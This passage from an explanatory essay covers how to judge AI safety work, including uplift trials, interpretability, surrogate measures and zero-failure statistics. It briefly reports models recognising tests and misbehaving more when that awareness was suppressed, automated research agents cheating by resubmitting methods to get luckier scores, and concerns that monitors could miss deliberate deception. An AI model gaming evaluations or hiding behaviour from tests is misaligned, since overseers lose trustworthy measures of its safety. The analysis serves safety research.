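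Coefficient Giving has since sped up its process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the organisation approved one initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if powerful AI is close, but it makes the outcome depend more on who reviews the application.

For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had a Claude model write 135 safety research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The study measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

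Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The study's headline figure of 77% describes agreement on the clearest cases, 92 pairs of proposals chosen because a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other.

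In 17% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, which would be easy to fix. More careful reading wouldn't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently.

Real funders probably agree more often than this. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the proposals may have been more alike than real applications because a single model wrote them all. But the researchers already had a written rubric and numerical scores, which suggests that formal scoring alone would not make funders' decisions consistent, and even consistent decisions could be wrong.

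### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Funders rarely learn that a link in the causal chain has failed, but research teams sometimes do. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had an ambitious theory of change, which Amodei, the company's chief executive, set out in an essay. They would learn how AI models work internally before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, so that developers could find dangerous tendencies inside a model instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

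The first link proved harder than they had hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers matched combinations of artificial neurons to concepts in a very small model. By 2024 and 2025, teams mapping the same larger model got different results. A combination labelled "God" might respond to text with no connection to religion. Lie detectors and other tools built on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

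In December 2026 Anthropic's team moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey explained in a note on its priorities. Translating a model's internal activity into text had proved more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes the activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the description has left something out.

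A developer has already used this approach to diagnose a minor fault in a model, which is evidence of a kind missing from the Timaeus case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the method helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic also bases some of the monitors it runs on its products on tools of this type, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

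The shorter horizon lets the team find out sooner whether its work is useful, but it also makes it easier to succeed at the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends testing progress on practical proxy tasks. Its main example is an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could often tell when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal for this awareness, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, accepts that result but objects that researchers have no set way to notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. Anthropic's team will face the same problem if its monitors catch today's faults but miss deliberate deception by a more capable model.

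### Did safety advocates start the race?

A project can succeed at every visible step and still do harm, and one large backfire can outweigh many modest successes. Critics of AI safety often point to the founding of DeepMind. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's own institute. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first company whose stated mission was to build AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Google later bought DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic.

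The unfavourable reading is that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped to start it. Defenders answer that someone would have built these companies anyway, perhaps a little later and with less concern for safety. Both sides agree about the introduction, so the dispute is over what would have happened without it. DeepMind's early correspondence with investors could narrow that dispute. The introduction changed little if other investors were ready to fund the company, but it may have changed a great deal if they had all refused and the founders were about to give up. The correspondence would not settle whether a later start under different founders would have been safer.

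*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an October 2026 argument about Anthropic between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed signs that the company was accelerating AI, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei listed costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

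Calvin's list also included Claude's role in developing its own successors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February. A newer entry for Amodei's list comes from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, which reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work.

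This evidence doesn't distinguish the two readings very well, because a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer would both race and make expensive concessions to safety. How its rivals respond would be more informative. Anthropic's presence at the frontier restrains the field if OpenAI and Google slow down when it does, and speeds the field up if they bring launches forward whenever it releases a stronger model. The companies' internal launch schedules, and the reasons staff gave for changing them, would be the closest to conclusive evidence.

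### The dispute over human feedback

Critics make a similar charge against reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Resolution's founders call the method today's primary alignment technique and credit Irving with an important early role in developing it at OpenAI and DeepMind.

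The method also helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that people would pay for. Critics argue that safety researchers removed an obstacle to commercial AI and drew in investment that sped up the AI race. Defenders reply that companies had ample reason to solve this problem themselves, and could have made much of the same progress by training models on good answers written by people. They add that safety researchers needed a working method before they could study its failures.

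An experiment could test part of this dispute. A developer could take a model from before ChatGPT, train one copy only on written examples and another with human feedback as well, and see which one customers preferred and by how much. A small difference would support the defenders. If the difference were large, the next question would be how soon commercial teams would have found the method on their own, which company records from those years might show. Even proof that human feedback sped up commercial AI by a year would not settle whether it did more harm than good. The same training makes models more likely to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody knows how many attacks those refusals have prevented.

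## Experiments on people and models

Company records might show what staff would have done without a piece of safety research, but an evaluator still has to infer the counterfactual from them. Experimenters can create the counterfactual, though usually for only one step in the causal chain. In some trials, they randomly assign people to receive help from an AI model and measure how much it adds to what those people could do without it. That added ability limits how much harm a safeguard against misuse can prevent. In tests on models, they measure whether a training method or a filter changes a model's behavior.

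### The Active Site laboratory trial

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a task that comes from access to an AI model. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology, ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

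The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

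The interval is this wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This is weaker evidence than the registered outcome because they chose the analysis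 after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses much more of the data.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their completion of complex laboratory procedures. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Many participants also made limited use of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

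### From uplift to harms averted

A safeguard on a model can only remove the danger that the model adds. In the simplest case:

Harms averted per year = attempts × baseline success rate × (uplift − 1) × share of the increase removed

Uplift here is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt an attack twice a year and succeed 1% of the time without AI. If the uplift is 1.5 and a safeguard removes 80% of the increase in the success rate, the safeguard averts 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008 harms a year, or one every 125 years on average.

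Active Site's intervals for uplift both include 1, the value at which the safeguard averts nothing, but this is not evidence that uplift is absent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that would matter, then test whether the data rule it out. Their example is a fivefold increase, which the Active Site trial appears to rule out for mid-2025 models on these tasks, though a smaller uplift could still be worth preventing.

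| Uplift | Basis | Harms averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes no difference | 0 |
| 1.42 | Active Site's pooled estimate | 0.007 |
| 1.5 | Invented example | 0.008 |
| 2.62 | Top of Active Site's intervals | 0.026 |
| 5 | Example threshold from Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.064 |

A funder who thinks uplift is equally likely to be 1 or 2 should expect the safeguard to avert half of 0.016, or 0.008, so the uncertainty lowers the estimate but doesn't make it zero.

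The other terms in the formula need separate evidence. Active Site paid its participants, so its trial can't show whether AI would lead more people to try. If AI also raised the number of attempts from two to three a year, expected successes would rise from 0.02 to 0.045 a year, and the same safeguard would avert 0.02 harms a year instead of 0.008. The 80% figure would have to come from a different trial that randomly assigned people a model with or without the safeguard.

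Uplift on a laboratory task also differs from uplift on an attack. If an attack needs many steps, small gains could compound. Ten independent steps, each 1.1 times as likely to succeed, make the whole sequence about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. But if AI can't help with one of the necessary steps, such as obtaining a controlled material, the attack may remain out of reach.

Forecasters expect the effect on actual outbreaks to be smaller than the formula implies. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the Active Site results, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among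 those who answered both times. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, their median was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is reasonable because many of the outbreaks they had in mind would not involve a novice using AI.

These forecasts rely on judgement to link laboratory skill to harm, and the same people had misjudged the trial itself. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, of whom there were only 17, were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

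### Newer models and written plans

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.4.

The difference may arise because laboratory work takes manual skill that text can't convey, or because participants got bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at how participants chose materials, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at this step because they had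 requested the correct items, among others. According to the notebooks, many then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on part is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. The 41% may be somewhat too high, because people who could spot bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the difference affects what we can infer from the trial about newer models, because poor manual skill would hold back users of any chatbot, whereas better models can avoid giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

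Developers' own trials of newer models have mostly tested only written plans. In a trial described in the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete laboratory procedure, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, significantly fewer than a group of six with only the internet. The ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which was worse than the 5.6 averaged by ten people using the still older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. The groups are small and the Opus 4.5 participants had an extra day, so a difference of one error is hard to interpret. No participant wrote a procedure that would have worked.

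Amazon ran a larger study of attack planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used AI from the start, some had only public tools, and some began without AI and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings in all four domains, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A test of instruction quality alone would have flagged all four domains instead of one.

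Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam, a new model, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Because there were few participants and one was a large outlier, Reflection says it can conclude only that neither model materially helps novices. That doesn't follow, because a small sample with an outlier is a reason to draw no conclusion, and comparing two AI models can't show how either compares with having no AI.

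Reflection's comparison would still be useful in a larger trial, because the right comparison group depends on the decision. Active Site compared AI with the internet, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Both baselines measure what AI as a whole has added. A developer deciding whether to release one more model, or a funder deciding whether to pay for a safeguard on it, needs to compare that model with whatever an attacker would otherwise use. If an equally capable model is freely available without safeguards, even a perfect safeguard on the new one prevents almost no harm, however large the uplift.

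None of these trials covers the most capable models now on sale. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Using the 2025 laboratory result to rebut that judgement would be a mistake.

### Why AI is awkward to test on people

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Researchers did not expect to publish three of them, because of security or commercial concerns, so the public record may be missing some of the more worrying results.

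The difficulty most specific to AI is that the treatment changes during the trial. A drug stays the same throughout, but Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Paskov and colleagues suggest keeping fixed versions of models for research. Researchers could then tell which model produced an effect, but they would be testing an older model.

Control groups are also becoming artificial. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, and soon there may be few people who ordinarily work without AI. Participants' skill with AI is changing too, so a result from novices in 2025 may not apply to novices in 2027, even if they use the same model. Paskov and colleagues recommend shared sets of tasks and agreed control conditions, which would at least let researchers compare trials from different years.

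Some of these problems are easier to handle in cybersecurity, where practice tasks can be much closer to real attacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges with or without AI. Someone who breaks into a simulated network has done most of what a real intruder does, except evade active defenders.

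### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

Experiments on models are much cheaper than trials on people, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor and saw the score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

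The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on another would score zero, although its ordinary average would be one third. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

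For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise, so anyone who pays for safety work by its benchmark results could be paying for a gain that exists only on that benchmark.

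The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the best of many inflates the result. Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

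The experiment shows that these methods change how small models behave on tests, but whether they would make frontier models safer depends on several other things. Chen and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, using only about 2,400 training examples. The model that Anthropic released scored 72%. But the 65% is again the best of many attempts on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on, and the early version had already had some safety training, so not all of the score is due to Sonnet 5.

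A correction would also have to last through the rest of a frontier model's training. Developers now put their models through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring a fault back, and Chen and colleagues did not test for this. The audit's results must also reflect how the model behaves when it isn't being audited. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the large models better at recognising tests, which removes one source of false improvement. This doesn't address any ability to recognise tests that a model already had, which is the problem researchers found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fault also has to appear often enough for the agents to measure it, so the method doesn't help with failures too rare to show up in tests.

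### When an intermediate measure can replace the harm

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent irregular heartbeats. Drugs could suppress the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to continue the drug or take a placebo.

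Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. The patients on the drugs had seemed to be doing well based on their heartbeats, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The doctors had the correlation right. Their mistake was to assume that a drug which improved the measure would improve survival by the same route and do nothing else. In general:

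Effect on harm = (effect on measure × effect of measure on harm) + effect by other routes

For CAST's drugs, the effect by other routes was harmful and larger than any benefit. An intermediate measure is a valid substitute for the harm only if the last term is close to zero, or at least known. The statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of this condition in 1989. It requires that once we know the value of the measure, also knowing who got the treatment doesn't help us predict who comes to harm. A measure can meet the condition for one treatment but not another, so a benchmark that works well for judging filters may be misleading for judging a new training method.

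Several other routes are plausible in AI safety. If a filter cuts the share of dangerous requests that a model answers from 20% to 1%, attackers may move to a different model, or the developer may feel safe enough to release a more powerful one. Likewise, training a model against a test for deception could improve its score either by making it more honest or by teaching it to recognise the test.

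Medical researchers validate a substitute measure by checking across many trials whether the treatments that improved it most also prevented the most deaths. AI researchers can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, but they can do it for earlier links in the causal chain, such as whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve in a laboratory. Results so far are not encouraging. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221, yet biologists recruited by Anthropic still wrote procedures with about four fatal errors when they used it.

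Vaccaro and colleagues propose a systematic version of this check. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are, and accept a safe task as a stand-in for a dangerous one if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on comparable tasks. That threshold is low for a safety decision, since up to three quarters of the variation would remain unexplained and the data would still not include the dangerous task. They also propose predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. This would keep up with model releases much better than an eight-week trial, but a handful of past trials is too few to estimate how much weight each benchmark should get.

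Even a poor substitute can help rule out a threat. If an attack requires knowledge that the user lacks, a model's failure on a test of that knowledge is good evidence that it can't make the attack possible. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the attacker may face other obstacles. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes this point about developers' biological tests, which arguably miss important physical obstacles. It finds that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build weapons, but considers Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards as a precaution.

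### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Scores on a safety benchmark can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave dozens of language models a general capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely it correlated with the models' scores on various safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including a popular test of truthfulness, but others, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks, did not. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for a developer presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

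A funder needs to know how much a score would have risen without the safety work. Suppose a truthfulness score rises by 10 points between two generations of a model, and the usual relationship with capability predicts a rise of 8. A safety team that claims all 10 points has caused at most about 2. The problem is worse if capability also raises the risk of the target harm, because the score then improves as the danger grows. Similarly, the drugs in CAST reduced irregular heartbeats but also reduced patients' chances of survival.

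A test's correlation with capability is a problem when a high score is supposed to mean that a model is safe. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge should rise with capability, because a more capable model is usually more dangerous if misused, and no one presents a high score on these tests as evidence of safety.

Research since 2024 shows that safety scores can improve without a general gain in capability. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after half an hour of training, and did not let the agents copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Their capability check would reject a method that made a model less capable, but not one that made it more capable. Still, such brief training probably added little general ability, so most of the improvement must have come from the methods. A funder could use the same design for a grant by asking for results on one model with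 and without the new method, along with its scores on ordinary capability tests, instead of a chart of successive models getting safer.

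## What can be inferred when no failure has been seen

Experiments on AI models work best when failures are common enough to count, but testers may run thousands of trials without seeing any of the most serious failures. That result still limits how high the failure rate can be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a model fails with the same probability, p, on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

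(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, at least one failure would have shown up more than 95% of the time. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a particular complication can rule out rates above about 3%, but not lower rates.

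With 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with 95% confidence that a model will fail no more than once, on average, over its whole period of use, testers need three times as many clean tests as the model will have uses. A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

The formula gives the right limit only if the number of trials is counted correctly. If an automated grader catches half of all failures, 10,000 clean tests are equivalent to only 5,000, and the limit doubles. A lack of independence between trials can raise the limit much more. A tester who collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 results but only 100 draws from the range of things people might type. If some prompts reliably cause a failure, the tester can say only that they make up less than about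 3% of that range, which is a hundred times the limit of 0.0003 that 10,000 independent trials would give.

The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, so it misleads people who treat it as an estimate. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when decision makers combine several such limits, and comparisons between interventions can become incoherent. Suppose one filter blocked all 100 attacks in a test and another let through 20 of 1,000. A buyer who compares the first filter's upper limit (3%) with the second's observed rate (2%) will choose the second, although the first had no failures in testing.

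### How the answer depends on prior belief

Bayesian analysis avoids this mistake by treating both filters in the same way. It starts with a prior, which describes what someone believed about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. One convenient kind of prior treats the earlier belief as if it came from imaginary trials, with a failures and b successes. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is:

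a ÷ (a + b + n)

If a and b are both 1, the expected failure rate is about 1% for the first filter and about 2.1% for the second, so the buyer would now choose the first.

When nobody has seen a failure, conclusions depend heavily on the prior. The table shows what four people with different priors should conclude from the same 10,000 failure-free tests.

| Belief before testing | Expected failure rate afterwards | Expected failures in a billion uses |
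|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a = b = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance (a = b = ½) | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| The rate is around 1 in a million (a = 1, b = 1 million) | 1 in 1.01 million | 990 |
| There is a 50% chance that failure is impossible; otherwise as in the first row | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

The first two people both claim to know nothing in advance, yet one expects twice as many failures as the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point and recommends putting all the available information into the prior, aiming to be candid instead of conservative. That is sensible advice, but people must then argue about which prior to use. The third person expected 1,000 failures in a billion uses before the tests and 990 after them, so the testing barely changed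 the estimate.

Anyone who thinks that failure might be impossible needs a reason to think so. For a short program, the reason could be an engineer's proof that the program is correct. But a language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so hardly any output has a probability of exactly zero.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years, and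 testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an experimental program and assumed that its failure rate would keep falling at the same pace with each repair. They calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the rate low enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones cause failures too rarely for testers to find them.

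Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance and watches a system run for T hours without failure:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T ÷ (T + t)

A clean record alone justifies only 50% confidence that the system will run for as long again without failure. To have that much confidence in a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims the system will run for a million without failure must have practically believed that before testing.

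A repair also makes the earlier operating record less informative, because it can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. A new AI model is a bigger change and starts with no operating record of its own, so most of the evidence about it has to come from its predecessors. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a developer with ten safe releases, that is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the eleventh model is similar to the first ten and that all ten were safe, not just lucky.

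Developers might combine several moderately reliable safeguards to get a very reliable system, but the gain is smaller if the safeguards tend to fail on the same attacks. If a model's own refusals and a separate filter each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs don't fail independently, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose that 1% of attacks are hard, and that each safeguard misses a random tenth of these and none of the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 attempts, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

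None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Butler and Finelli concede that testing could establish a failure rate of one in a billion in an average of 16 days if the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with a numerical ceiling they never proposed. They say that cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible, but that the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the checker detects wrong answers.

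A developer can test a language model on millions of prompts in parallel, a scale of testing nobody could reach with aircraft. The harder questions now are whether the prompts resemble real use and whether the grader notices every failure.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

Driving is a useful comparison because the harm can be counted. In 2016 RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That distance comes from the zero-failure bound and equals 3 divided by the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

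Waymo has now driven about that far. Fortune reported in November 2026 on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. But at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That death matters little for judging Waymo's software, but it belongs in a comparison with the human rate of 1.09, which includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless.

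What can be inferred changes sharply with each death. At the human rate, we would expect about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that Waymo's cars cause 82% fewer deaths, or about 0.5.

| Deaths in 270 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Which rate the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | The lower rate, by 11 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | The lower rate, by 2 to 1 |
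| 2 | 2.3 | The human rate, by almost 3 to 1 |

Two crashes could therefore reverse the conclusion from a record that took years to build.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a reduction is easier to detect. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In RAND's figures, people suffered about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, some 70 times the number of deaths. At that rate, 270 million miles would bring around 200 injuries, and luck could not plausibly explain a fall to about 40.

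It is unclear whether injuries are a good intermediate measure for deaths, since the two may not fall together. Driverless cars never drive drunk, which could reduce deaths even more than injuries, but they might also make rare mistakes that are unusually deadly. Comparing Waymo's death rate with the national rate is also difficult because the national rate includes rural roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. AI catastrophes have no equally common lesser harm to count, although near misses can provide some of the missing data.

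### What quiet years show

Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than miles without a death. Suppose a harm would occur once in 50 years on average, and an intervention may have halved that rate. The chance of 20 years without the harm is 67% if the intervention does nothing (e^−0.4) and 82% if it works (e^−0.2), a likelihood ratio of only 1.22 in favour of the intervention working. A funder who initially gave the intervention a 50% chance of working should raise that to 55%.

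In general:

Odds in favour = e^(reduction in yearly rate × years)

Here the reduction is 0.01 a year, so it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the intervention works. If the intervention eliminated the harm altogether, it would still take 150 years. One catastrophe during the 20 years would count against the intervention by only 1.6 to 1.

This calculation is also too favourable to the intervention, because it assumes the original rate is known. A sceptic might say that the harm would have happened only once in 1,000 years even without the intervention. Twenty years without the harm are 1.46 times as likely on that view as they are if the rate is once in 50 years and the intervention does nothing. That ratio is higher than the one for the view that the intervention works, so a long period without the harm is better evidence that the danger was small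 than that anybody reduced it.

The record would be more informative if it covered more companies or if the risk were growing. If ten companies could each cause the harm independently, 20 years would supply 200 company-years, and the odds in favour of the intervention would rise to about 7 to 1. If the rate of harm without the intervention doubled every five years, 20 years without a failure would favour the intervention by about 3 to 1. Both figures depend on how the risk would behave without the intervention, which is a matter of judgement when the harm has never been observed.

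### Forecasting from queries that did not fail

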